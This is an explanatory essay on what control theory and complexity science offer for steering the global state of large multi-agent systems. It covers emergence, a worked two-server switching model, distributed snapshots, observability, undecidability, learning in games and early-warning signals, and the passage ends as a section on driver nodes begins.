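# Controlling the global behaviour of large agent populations: what complexity science can and cannot do

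## What does it mean to control the global state of many agents?

Controlling the global state of many agents means bringing the whole population into a chosen condition and keeping it there while each agent still decides for itself what to do. A traffic authority, for example, tries to keep a motorway moving without driving the cars. A stock exchange, which doesn't place the orders, has the same problem when trading programs begin to sell to one another faster than anyone can follow.

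Control theory and complexity science both bear on this problem. Control theory, a branch of engineering and mathematics, studies how to make a system do what its operator wants. It developed around machines. Complexity science studies how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts, and it borrows from physics, biology, economics and computing. Complexity scientists have explained many of these patterns, but in 2005 a group of European computer scientists concluded that the explanations mostly do not help the people who have to design or run such systems.

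### Agents and what they produce together

An agent is a program, robot, animal or person that chooses its own actions in response to what it observes. Computer scientists often use the word more narrowly. *Agent Technology*, a research roadmap by Luck, McBurney and colleagues (2005), defines an agent as a computer system capable of flexible, autonomous action in changing and unpredictable surroundings. One of its cases is a freight system, built by Whitestein Technologies originally for the carrier DHL, in which each lorry has its own agent. When a load could be reassigned, the agents of nearby lorries bid for it in a kind of auction, and the cheapest delivery wins. A set of agents whose actions affect one another, as these do, is a multi-agent system.

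In a closed system, one team designs all the agents, which share the same broad goals. In an open system, agents built and owned by different parties can join or leave. An example is an online purchasing market where any supplier can enter its own bidding program. Luck and colleagues found that most multi-agent systems at the time were closed. They expected open ones to follow, first within single industries and later across them.

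The global state is the condition of the whole population. An observer can describe it in full, agent by agent, or summarise it in a few numbers. An order parameter is one such number. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) gives the example of diners choosing a restaurant. Some avoid any restaurant that is less than 10% full, others want it to be at least 20% full, and the pickiest want more. Once the restaurant is 10% full, the first group comes in. Their arrival may well take it past 20%, which brings in the second group, and so on. The order parameter here is the share of seats taken. The restaurant fills because of the diners' individual thresholds and the order in which they arrive, although no diner set out to fill it. Emergence is population-level behaviour like this, which arises from interaction and is not written into any single agent.

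The restaurant also has attractors. An attractor is a state or cycle into which a system settles from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. The restaurant stays nearly empty below the first threshold and fills above it. An owner who seats a few friends in the window at seven o'clock moves the restaurant from one attractor to the other without controlling what any stranger does.

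Emergent behaviour can also be unwelcome. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a large system may deadlock even if its engineers have shown that each agent is safe on its own. For example, if four drivers reach a crossroads at the same time and each gives way to the car on the right, all four are driving safely but none of them moves.

Researchers disagree about what else the word "emergence" should imply. Boschetti, Prokopenko and colleagues found no standard definition in the literature, and they thought this held back the building of tools to detect and model emergence. Many authors add that an emergent pattern must be irreducible to the parts. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes irreducibility a condition for calling a population of AI agents a society, along with large numbers and sustained interaction, so two or three programs negotiating a price do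 not qualify. Irreducibility is an unhelpful requirement for control, because if nobody could derive the pattern from the agents' rules, nobody could choose rules to produce it. The weaker definition, behaviour that arises from interaction and that no single agent contains, is enough for this purpose, and it leaves open how hard the behaviour is to derive.

### Explaining, predicting and steering

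Explaining a pattern means showing, after the event, how it came about. Predicting it means saying beforehand what will happen. Steering means choosing interventions so that the global state reaches, or stays within, a range chosen in advance. People often treat these as stages of a single progression, with steering as the highest. Liu and Barabási (2016) come close to this view in *Control Principles of Complex Networks* when they call the ability to control a complex system a reflection of our ultimate understanding of it.

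The history of engineering does not support this very well. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but cannot change them. Conversely, people have controlled machines they could not fully explain. Liu and Barabási themselves describe the centrifugal governor, a pair of balls that an engine spins around an axis. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and open valves, which releases steam, lowers the pressure and slows the engine. Millers used governors in windmills from the 17th century and James Watt put one on the steam engine, but James Clerk Maxwell gave the first definitive mathematical description only in 1868. People therefore used governors for well over a century before anyone had properly explained them, and they did not have to forecast the load on the engine.

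Feedback makes control of the global state possible. The controller measures the difference between the actual and desired states and uses it to choose the next intervention. This is important in large populations, where small differences can grow and spoil a forecast, because feedback corrects errors as they appear instead of requiring someone to foresee them. It requires a measurement of the state and a correction of the right size.

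*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Someone whose goal is for the marble to reach the bottom of the bowl controls nothing, because it would roll there anyway. A regulator who calms one panic by luck has not shown control either, because the success may not be repeatable. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a road authority may keep the average speed on a motorway at its target while hardly any driver arrives on time.

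*Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (di Bernardo, 2026) distinguishes direct control, in which every agent receives an input, from indirect control, in which a small number of leaders or herders move a larger crowd that receives none. The proprietor's friends in the window are an example of indirect control. In both cases, the controller has to turn observations of individuals into a description of the whole population, and then turn the correction for the population into actions that particular individuals can take.

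### The verdict of 2005

The discouraging assessment of 2005 drew on *Complexity and emergent behaviour in ICT systems* (Bullock and Cliff, 2004), an independent review written for the UK government's Foresight programme. According to Foresight's *Science Review Summary* of that work, a car or a television is complicated but not complex, because its many components work together predictably. A car's brake, for example, does what the driver expects. The summary classes an ant colony or the World Wide Web as complex because nobody can work out its behaviour directly from the properties of its parts.

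Bullock and Cliff thought that the data systems that support banking, power and food distribution had grown too large for traditional engineering methods. The usual statistical tools also fitted poorly, because they work best where small causes have small effects. Consultancies were already selling products with features from complexity research, but industrial customers wanted more assurance of predictable behaviour than anyone could give. The summary nonetheless holds out the possibility that researchers would find the underlying laws "in the next few years", so that engineers could build systems as robust as ecosystems and as predictable as simple machines.

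The summary also rules out central control of a complex system, saying it would slow the system to a halt. That is true if one computer has to approve every action of every component, but not in general, because a central authority can also set a single rule, or a single number in a rule, and then let the agents act on their own.

In September 2005, Luck and colleagues published a roadmap on behalf of AgentLink III, a network of 192 organisations funded by the European Commission. They had consulted specialists in Europe and beyond for eighteen months, and they looked ahead to 2015. They considered the management of complex adaptive systems vitally important to modern societies and pointed to the large electricity failures of 2003 in North America and Italy. They also described malaria, where parasites, mosquitoes, people and drugs interact so intricately that a new treatment may have unintended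 effects. But they wrote that the science of complex adaptive systems was "still in its infancy" and gave little guidance to the designers and controllers of specific systems.

A designer who wants a certain global behaviour must give the agents local behaviours that produce it, and can identify those only with a theory of emergence. Luck and colleagues wrote that "too few" such theories existed and that the existing ones needed improvement. Physicists and biologists each had ways of modelling large systems, but it was unclear how far these were equivalent, or what any of them offered software engineering or system control. The balance between letting a system adapt and keeping it predictable was unresolved in theory and in practice, and Luck and colleagues also worried about trust. The tenth of their fifteen recommendations was to establish the relevance of complex adaptive systems to the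 design, implementation and control of large multi-agent systems, which was not yet clear, and to develop techniques for using complex adaptive systems in that work.

This was a research community's considered opinion and was not based on an experiment. But agent researchers had no obvious reason to disparage complexity science, since they hoped to use it. They expected that it might affect design and control as it matured and, citing Bullock and Cliff, thought that agent-based simulations could help people plan interventions.

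Others had been much harsher. In *From Complexity to Perplexity*, the science journalist John Horgan (1995) reported on the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, then the best-known centre of complexity research, where some members hoped for a unified theory of economies, immune systems and computer networks. He found doubters inside the institute as well as outside. Jack Cowan, one of its founders, complained of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers saw a simulation that looked like something in nature and took it for a model of that thing. The biologist John Maynard Smith called artificial life, the branch that simulates living things on computers, "basically a fact-free science".

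James Crutchfield, himself a Santa Fe researcher, raised the objection that matters most for control, which is that a useful theory needs mechanisms as well as statistics. This bears on the work of the physicist Per Bak, who had noticed that avalanches in a sandpile, earthquakes and stock-market fluctuations all follow a similar curve, with large events rarer than small ones in a regular proportion. Experimenters disputed whether real sandpiles behave that way. If the curve is right for markets, a regulator would know how often to expect a crash of a given size, but would not know which trading rule to change.

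Horgan's article is journalism, and it mainly criticises the unified theory, which a designer can do without. Years later, in Scientific American's *Can Engineers and Scientists Ever Master "Complexity"?*, Horgan was still sceptical about complexity research but granted that engineers build and manage extraordinarily complex systems for energy, transport and food.

Four years after the roadmap, complexity researchers gave a more optimistic account that differed little on this point. In *Complex systems science*, Johnson, Bourgine and Hales (2009) told the European Commission that the field had made considerable progress and was delivering rigorous theory, but that research was only "beginning to address" the engineering of robust, adaptable systems. Computer systems still failed when somebody added new parts, and generally could not repair themselves. Johnson and colleagues listed as successes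 commercial software that scheduled 2,000 London taxis and a tenth of the world's seagoing crude-oil tanker capacity. These are real achievements of agent technology, if one accepts what is largely the developers' own account. But the taxis belonged to one company's fleet and the tankers to one company's operation, so neither case included the hard part of an open system. Johnson and colleagues were also asking for a new research programme, which gave them a reason to stress both the progress and the gaps.

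### What a controller needs

Liu and Barabási offer a more exact account of what was missing. The traditional theory of complex systems, they write, concentrated on measuring and modelling, and the control of complex networks became an important topic in statistical physics only recently. Control typically has three prerequisites:

1. an accurate map of the network of interactions between the components;
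2. a quantitative description of the laws by which each component changes over time;
3. the ability to influence the state of some selected components.

For most complex systems, at least part of this is missing. Biologists' maps of the interactions between proteins in human cells covered less than 20% of the possible pairs when Liu and Barabási wrote. Engineers may have an accurate wiring diagram of a communication network but lack equations for the traffic on it. In some biochemical systems, the network and the form of the equations are well understood, but nobody has measured the reaction rates in those equations.

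Liu and Barabási argue that researchers can settle many basic questions about control before the description is complete, and the example of the governor suggests the same. Agents add difficulties that proteins do not. The map changes whenever an agent joins or leaves, and the laws change when agents learn. Meeting the third prerequisite in a laboratory requires the right instrument, but in an open system it depends on whether the agent's owner agrees.

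### A worked example: two servers

A small model shows what a designer can and cannot achieve. In it, many programs need computing power, and each can use either of two identical servers. At every step, all of them learn which server is busier. Programs on the quieter server stay, and each program on the busier server switches with probability *p*.

Let *x* be the share of programs on the busier server, which serves as the order parameter. At each step a share *px* leaves, so that server keeps (1 − *p*)*x* and the other has 1 − (1 − *p*)*x*. If the crowding is severe and *p* is small, the busier server may stay busier for several steps before its share drops below half. From then on the two servers change places at every step, and the larger share goes from *x* to 1 − (1 − *p*)*x*. The larger share stays constant when these two values are equal, which gives *x* = 1/(2 − *p*). Any departure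 from that value shrinks by the factor 1 − *p* at each step, so the attractor is a cycle in which each server's share alternates between 1/(2 − *p*) and (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*).

| Switching probability *p* | Busier server | Quieter server | Steps for a server that starts with everybody to fall below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 58.8% | 41.2% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 7 |
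| 0.01 | 50.3% | 49.7% | 69 |

With *p* = 1, all the programs switch back and forth together and one server is always idle. Each program behaves sensibly on its own, but the combined result is the worst possible. With *p* = 0.1, the load stays between about 47% and 53%. The designer controls the overall load by choosing *p*, without telling any program where to go. A smaller *p* reduces the swing but takes longer to clear a real pile-up (last column).

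The formulas are a mean-field description, a set of equations for the share of agents in each condition that becomes exact only as the population grows without limit. With 1,000 programs and *p* = 0.1, about 53 of the 526 programs on the busier server should move at each step. Because each program moves or stays at random, the actual number will typically differ from 53 by about seven.

At *p* = 1, all agents respond to the same news at once, so the population overcorrects. Outdated information makes this worse. Huberman and Hogg described a family of models with delayed information in 1988, according to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), and Youssefmir and Huberman studied a later version in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*. The agents choose between two resources at random moments, using imprecise and outdated information about the payoff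 from each. With perfect and immediate information, the population settles where both resources give the same payoff. When the information is delayed, the share of agents using each resource oscillates, sometimes chaotically.

Making the information even less precise can help. *Beliefs and Cooperation* finds, in a related model of agents deciding whether to cooperate, that more uncertainty or more variety among the agents damps this kind of oscillation whatever the delay. In the two-resource model, though, uncertainty also shifts the population away from the best division and towards an even split.

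Youssefmir and Huberman tested a cleverer remedy that Hogg and Huberman had proposed. Agents choose among 100 strategies that differ in the age of the information they use, and strategies that earn more attract more agents. In the equations for a very large population, 99% of the agents start with the freshest information. The system is chaotic at first and then settles down, though no one selected the resulting mix of strategies.

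A simulation with 5,000 agents mostly stayed near the balance, but it also had sudden bursts of instability that the solution of the equations does not show. Many different mixes of strategies keep the system stable, and the population drifts at random among them until it occasionally reaches one that does not. The remedy then restores stability. In a simpler version with three strategies, bursts were more frequent but ended sooner when agents changed strategy more often.

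Engineers face the same kind of instability in ordinary computing. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) describes a scenario with two automatic layers. The first misclassifies a legitimate rush of visitors as an attack and blocks them. The second detects the fall in traffic and shuts down spare machines. When the first layer lets the visitors back in, fewer machines are running, and the system oscillates and collapses within minutes. One proposed safeguard is to make a system stay in each mode of operation long enough, on average, before switching. Lowering *p* relies on much the same idea.

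All three of Liu and Barabási's prerequisites hold in the two-server model. The map is trivial, the law is the switching rule, and the designer can set *p*. But the prerequisites hold only if every owner accepts the rule. If one owner has a fifth of the programs and makes them switch every time, while the rest keep to *p* = 0.1, each server's load swings between about 62% and 38%. The programs that switch every time fare worst, because they move together and always end up on the busier server.

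An owner who has worked out the cycle would do the opposite and write a program that always moves to the server that is busier now. Because the servers take turns being busier, that server will be the quieter one when the program arrives. A few such programs reduce the swing, and when they make up 5% of the population, the two servers are equally busy and the pattern the programs were exploiting is gone. Breaking the rule can therefore worsen the balance or improve it, depending on which rule the owner substitutes. The designer of an open system may be unable to find out which rule that is or to change it.

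## Can the global state be measured and predicted?

In the two-server model, every program learned at each step which server was busier. This requires a count of the programs on each server at the same moment, which is easy with two servers in one room. In a large distributed system, where agents run on separate machines and communicate only by messages, no observer can see all of them at one instant. Reports take time to arrive, and an agent may change state before the last one does.

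### Snapshots of a system without a common clock

Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), showed how to record a usable global state when each process (a running program) can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives, and the processes share no clock. They compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, too wide for a single picture. The photographers have to take several pictures at slightly different times and piece them together, and they cannot stop the birds from moving.

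Combining records made at different moments can produce a global state that never occurred. Suppose two programs, P and Q, pass a single printer permit back and forth. An observer records P while P holds the permit. P then sends it to Q, and the observer records the channel between them with the permit in transit. The combined record shows two permits. If the observer instead records the channel while it is empty, and P only after P has sent the permit, the combined record shows none. A controller who trusted these records would cancel a valid permit in the first case and issue a duplicate in the second.

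Chandy and Lamport's solution uses a special message called a marker:

1. The process that starts the snapshot records its own state, then sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else.
2. A process that receives its first marker records its own state, records the channel that brought the marker as empty, and sends markers along its own outgoing channels.
3. When a marker reaches a process that has already recorded its state, the process records the contents of that channel as the messages that arrived on it between the recording and the marker.

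In the example, P records that it has the permit, sends the marker and then sends the permit. Q receives the marker first, so it records that it doesn't have the permit and that the channel is empty. The snapshot correctly shows one permit. The method needs channels that deliver every message in order, but the system can keep running while the snapshot is taken.

The recorded state may never have occurred, but Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through it between its state at the start of the snapshot and its state at the end. Snapshots can therefore detect stable properties, which remain true once they become true. Deadlock, as among the four drivers at the crossroads, is an example. If the snapshot contains a deadlock, the system is deadlocked when the snapshot finishes. If it contains none, there was none when the snapshot began, although one may have formed since.

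The load on a server is not stable in this sense, and a snapshot may record a division of the load that never existed. For a number that rises and falls, a random sample is often more useful. A poll of 1,000 agents chosen at random gives the share using one server to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20, however large the population is. This holds only if the share changes little during the poll. Estimating a whole density, such as that of cars along a road, takes further techniques. Both methods also depend on the agents' cooperation. In an open system, an owner's program can stop the snapshot from finishing by ignoring markers, or distort both the snapshot and the poll by reporting a false state.

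### Working out what nobody has measured

A controller can sometimes measure part of a system's state and calculate the rest. In control theory, a system is observable if its measured outputs over a finite time, together with the known inputs, determine its full internal state. Liu and Barabási give the example of balancing a stick on the palm of the hand, where the state consists of the position and velocity of the top of the stick. Measuring only the position is enough, because the change in position over time gives the velocity.

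For linear systems there is an exact test. Let **x** be the list of *N* state variables, **u** the inputs and **y** the measurements, with

**x**′ = *A***x** + *B***u** and **y** = *C***x**,

where **x**′ is the rate of change of **x**. The system is observable if the matrices *C*, *CA*, *CA*², …, *CA*^(*N*−1), stacked on top of one another, have *N* independent rows. The measurements and their successive rates of change then supply enough equations to solve for all the unknowns. For the stick, *C* = (1, 0) and *CA* = (0, 1), which makes two independent rows for two variables.

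How much we can learn about the global state depends on which quantity we measure. In the two-server model, the total number of programs is the same at every step, so recording only the total doesn't show how the programs are divided between the servers. If we know the total and record the load on one server, we can find the other load by subtraction.

A system can pass the test and still yield an inaccurate estimate, because real measurements contain noise. In *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) studied linear networks of *N* nodes in which only *N*<sub>S</sub> nodes carry sensors. The uncertainty depends on which combination of variables is estimated, and for the worst combination the variance of the estimate grows roughly as *e*^(*N*/*N*<sub>S</sub>). Taken at face value, that formula implies that going from sensors on half the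 nodes to sensors on a tenth multiplies the worst variance by about 3,000.

This result applies to reconstructing every detail of the system, and most combinations of variables are much easier to estimate than the worst one. A controller who wants the average speed on a motorway, for example, does not have to reconstruct the speed of each car. Yan and colleagues point out that many complex systems need to work only within a small part of their possible range. The model is also linear, so for most real systems it holds only near an equilibrium.

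### What no general procedure can do

In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (2004), Edmonds and Bryson argued that prediction is not just a matter of calculation, even for a controller that knows the full state and every agent's program. They also argued that designers of multi-agent systems relied too heavily on logic. A formal specification states exactly, in a logical language, what a program should do. Edmonds and Bryson proved that no general procedure can turn every specification into a program that meets it, even where such a program exists, and that none can check whether a given program meets a given specification.

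The proof starts from Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Edmonds and Bryson consider a limited version, which asks only about the programs and inputs numbered 1 to *n*. The answers form a finite table, so some program contains the table, and one can specify that program exactly. If a general procedure could turn specifications into programs, anyone could use it to produce the table for any *n* and look up whether any given program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist. A general checking procedure would lead to the same contradiction, because one could generate every possible table of the right size and check each until one passed.

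This limit applies even to very simple agents. In what Edmonds and Bryson call a GASP system, each agent has a store of tokens and a fixed list of plans, and gains one token at every step. Under each plan, the agent gives single tokens to certain agents, then checks one agent's store and moves to one of two plans depending on whether that store is empty. GASP systems can carry out any computation that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can, so no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary GASP system will ever reach a particular plan.

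Edmonds and Bryson go too far when they also claim that it is impossible to decide whether a GASP system belongs to any given set of such systems. They rely on Rice's theorem, which covers what a system computes, but many facts about how a system is built are easy to check. For example, anyone can count the agents, or read the plans to see whether any of them gives tokens to agent 7.

Their result has two further limits. First, it depends on stores that can grow without end, whereas real agents have finite memories, so a population of them has a finite number of global states. In principle one could run such a system until a state repeated, but that may not help in practice, since 100 agents with ten possible states each have 10<sup>100</sup> global states between them. The second limit is more useful to a designer. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every system, but a designer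 needs an answer about only one, and can build that system so that the answer is easy to find. For example, a few lines of algebra settled the two-server model for any switching probability.

Edmonds and Bryson expected this reply. They criticise Wooldridge and Jennings, two prominent agent researchers, for advising designers to use no more than about ten agents and to keep them from being too complex or communicating too much. They argue that a system that follows this advice cannot cope with the messy surroundings in which people want to use agents. They have a point about open systems, but a system with many agents can still be simple to analyse if each has few choices.

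Their own proposal is to treat the intended behaviour of a system as a hypothesis and test it. Developers would publish their code with a set of predictions, the range of conditions under which they had tested each one, and the number of runs. This is sensible, because Youssefmir and Huberman's simulation showed occasional bursts of instability that the solution of their equations did not contain. But a test supports a prediction only within the range tested, and in an open system other owners can take the system outside that range without telling anyone.

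### Asking for less detail

Prediction may also take too long. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, noted that one can always calculate a physical system's behaviour by simulating every step. For some systems there may be no quicker method, so finding the state after a million steps requires working through all of them. Such a system is computationally irreducible, and a forecast of it on a computer no faster than the system itself would arrive too late to be useful.

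In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether this still holds if one wants less detail. They worked with cellular automata, rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule gives each cell a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 possible rules. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a rule that would predict the symbols without reference to the cells inside. They found one for 240 of the 256 automata.

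Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a 1 survives only between two other 1s. An unbroken run of 1s therefore loses one block at each end per step, so a run of 20 blocks disappears after ten steps of rule 128, or 30 steps of rule 146. Anyone who only needs to know how long the large solid areas last can calculate it in advance.

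A predictable description of a system can still be useless. Israeli and Goldenfeld found one for Rule 110, which has the full power of a Turing machine, but it records only whether the pattern 01010 is present. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so after the start the answer is always no. For 16 rules they found no simpler description, and they could not tell whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. A controller needs a summary that is both predictable and worth knowing, and a given system may not have one.

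### When averages are predictable

Air is the standard example of a system that can be summarised well. An office contains about 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, and according to *Prediction* (2010) the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The room's temperature and pressure are still easy to forecast, because there are so many molecules and they move almost independently. Large agent populations also have many members, but those members often don't act independently.

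Suppose that each of *N* agents chooses server A or server B with equal probability, and that the choices of any two agents have correlation *ρ*. The standard deviation of the share choosing A is

½ √[(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*].

If the agents are independent, *ρ* is zero and the formula reduces to 1/(2√*N*), which approaches zero as the population grows. If *ρ* is above zero, the result never falls below ½√*ρ*, however large the population.

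| Number of agents | Independent | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.158 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.050 | 0.158 |

With 10,000 independent agents, the share choosing A will almost always lie between 49% and 51%. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, the share typically deviates from 50% by about 16 percentage points, and adding more agents barely reduces this. The share is then about as unpredictable for a million agents as for ten independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 would also be easy to miss by examining agents in pairs.

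Agents' choices can be this correlated without any agent copying another. Suppose somebody tosses a coin in public, and each agent follows the coin with probability 0.32 and otherwise decides at random. This gives a correlation of about 0.1. In a large population, the share choosing A will then be close to 66% or 34%, depending on the coin, and almost never near the average of 50%. In practice, the shared influence might be a news item, a price feed, or a quirk of a language model that many of the agents run on.

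In this example, a controller who can see the coin can forecast the share almost as accurately as if the agents were independent. Finding and measuring what the agents have in common may therefore improve a forecast far more than collecting data on more agents.

### Agents that learn

The agents at the two servers followed a fixed rule. A population of learning agents is harder to predict because the agents change their behaviour in response to one another. Economists often assume that such a population will reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If it reliably did, a controller who knew every agent's payoffs could calculate the possible outcomes and ignore the learning.

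Predicting that a population will settle into a Nash equilibrium is not reliable in general. A learning process is uncoupled if each player adjusts its strategy according to its own payoffs and what the others are doing, without knowing the others' payoffs. This describes most agents in an open system. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled process in which strategies change smoothly, based only on the current state, leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium.

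In one of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples, three players in a circle each choose between two options, and each wants to differ from the next player. They cannot all succeed, and the only equilibrium is for each to choose at random with equal odds. If the third player's payoffs change slightly, the first player's equilibrium odds become, say, 51 to 49, while the others stay at 50–50. A process that always finds the equilibrium must keep the first player at those new odds. But the first player does not know the third player's payoffs, so it cannot tell the two games apart and must also stay at 51 to 49 in the original game, where it should return to 50–50. The same argument applies to each player. None of them corrects its own drift, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that this makes the equilibrium unstable.

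Uncoupled learning does, however, reach equilibrium in some families of games, including two-player games in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. In any game, it can also reach a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. Hart and Mas-Colell later found, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium that doesn't involve randomised strategies, if the game has one. This is closer to trial-and-error search, and it may take a long time.

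Other researchers have examined whether the difficulty comes from the players' limited information. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) reports games in which no process converges to the Nash equilibria, whatever the players know. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) narrow this result, which depends on a demanding definition of convergence and on a game with exact numerical coincidences among its payoffs. Almost no game has such coincidences, and in games without them, convergent processes do exist. In the simplest of these processes, the players all move directly to an equilibrium calculated in advance, but this calculation is believed to be infeasible for large games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every process that always converges has steps that are too hard to compute.

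Some questions about how learning agents will behave are also undecidable. In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) studied replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies that earn more than the average become more common. They constructed a game in which this process can simulate any Turing machine, so no general procedure can decide whether play will ever come near a given outcome. Averages are again easier to predict than details, since there are strong guarantees about what such learners achieve on average over time.

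These theorems show that badly behaved games exist, but not how common they are. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied how common they are in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* by drawing the payoffs at random. Each player keeps a score for every action. In each round, the player multiplies each score by 1 − *α* and adds what the action would have earned, so a large *α* means a short memory. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to *e*^(*β* × score), so a large *β* means a strong preference for the actions with the highest scores.

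When *α*/*β* is large, play settles into a single equilibrium. When it is small, players with common interests settle into one of many possible equilibria, while competing players mostly go round in cycles or behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until long-range forecasts are worthless. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, play settles only when *α*/*β* is above √(*e*(*p* − 1)), where *p* is the number of players. This threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred, so larger groups must be more forgetful or less selective for play to settle.

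Sanders and colleagues derived the threshold for games with an unlimited number of actions. They could simulate at most five players, with four actions each, and the theory matched those simulations only approximately. They also studied only one family of learning rules. Random payoffs are perhaps the greatest limitation, because the systems people build are not random. Traffic and server loads have a simple structure in which crowding makes an option worse for everybody, and learning often settles down in games of that type. The result is better evidence about markets, where many parties with conflicting aims adapt to one another, than about such systems. In a simulated game with three players, even the players' total payoff had calm and turbulent periods, much as financial markets do.

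A chaotic population may still be controllable, because short-range forecasts still work and feedback does not need long-range ones. A designer may also be able to move the system across the threshold and out of chaos by making the agents forget faster or respond less sharply, much as a lower switching probability steadied the two servers. However, the agents would then make less use of what they have learned.

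### Warnings before a sudden change

A controller that cannot forecast a population's path would still benefit from knowing that a sudden change is near. Such a change can happen at a tipping point, the value of a slowly changing condition at which the system's current attractor disappears or becomes unstable and the system moves to another. Researchers have looked for early-warning signals that would work without a detailed model of the system.

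Most of these signals depend on critical slowing down. If the bowl that holds a marble gradually becomes shallower, the marble takes longer to return to the bottom after each knock. Suppose a fraction *φ* of any disturbance remains after one step, and each step brings a new random knock of variance *σ*². The variance of the marble's position is then *σ*²/(1 − *φ*²), and the correlation between successive positions is *φ*. As *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3 and then to 50 times *σ*², and the time for half a disturbance to fade rises from one step to about seven and then to 69. An observer who sees both the variance and the correlation rise may infer that the bowl is becoming shallower.

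Early warning signals have worked in some cases. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake until its food web changed abruptly. Both the variance and the correlation rose before the change. But theory gives the most reason to expect a signal in lakes of this kind, and *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) found the signals to be of limited use even there.

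Theory leads us to expect some missed events. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) separates tipping caused by a slow change in conditions from tipping caused by a random shock or by conditions that change too quickly. Slowing down is expected only before the first kind. News that sends every trading program to the same side of the market would be a shock, and the earlier data may contain no warning of it. Even when conditions change slowly, the signal can come late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual indicators may appear only very close to the tipping point.

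False alarms from early warning signals are just as serious. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always produce the signals although they have no tipping point. The two-server model can also mislead an observer. If the designer lowers the switching probability from 0.1 to 0.01, departures from the regular cycle shrink by 1% per step instead of 10%, and the correlation between successive departures rises from 0.9 to 0.99. An observer could mistake this rise for a warning, although the system is no nearer to tipping.

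A test on honeybees comes closest to the problem of controlling agents, because a colony is a large population of agents that a beekeeper can monitor through a single number, the temperature of the hive. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, first used models to check whether a warning signal should exist. In these models, a colony shrinks as the death rate of its foraging bees rises, and it dies out at a critical rate. Slowing down should precede the extinction. They then simulated the colony and measured it at intervals from a tenth of a day to 200 days. With 10,000 days of data the indicators became statistically significant, but reliable detection required longer and denser records than beekeepers normally have.

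Finally, Proverbio and colleagues compared temperature records from real colonies that collapsed and colonies that survived. The expected trends were present but barely separated the two groups. A simple fall in average temperature separated them slightly better, but still not well. They attribute the poor separation partly to irregular noise and partly to hive temperature being an imperfect measure of a colony's strength. A beekeeper can therefore detect a real signal and still be unable to use it to identify which hives need help.

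The rarer an event is, the larger the share of false alarms from a weak warning signal. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 monitored systems are about to tip, and that an alarm detects 80% of them but also goes off for 20% of the others. It will give 16 correct warnings and 196 false ones, so only about one alarm in thirteen is correct. That may be acceptable if the response is a cheap inspection, but it is hardly acceptable if the response is to close a market.

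Unlike an ecologist who can only watch a lake, a controller can give the system a small push of known size and time the recovery. This gives a cleaner measurement from less data than waiting for random disturbances. The controller can also take into account its own recent changes, such as a new switching probability, that might explain a slower recovery. This method does not help against sudden shocks, and near a tipping point the push has to be small enough not to cause the change it is meant to detect.

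## How many agents must be driven to control a network?

Under indirect control, a controller sends signals to only a few agents, known as driver nodes, which influence the rest. The minimum number of drivers depends on the controller's aim. The most demanding aim is controllability, the ability to bring the system from any state to any other in finite time with suitable inputs. In 2011 three researchers showed how to calculate the number of drivers this requires using only a map of who influences whom. Critics soon pointed out that the number changes completely under different assumptions about the agents, and that controlling a system with that many drivers may require impossibly strong signals.

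### Kalman's test

The calculation uses the same linear model as the test for observability:

**x**′ = *A***x** + *B***u**.

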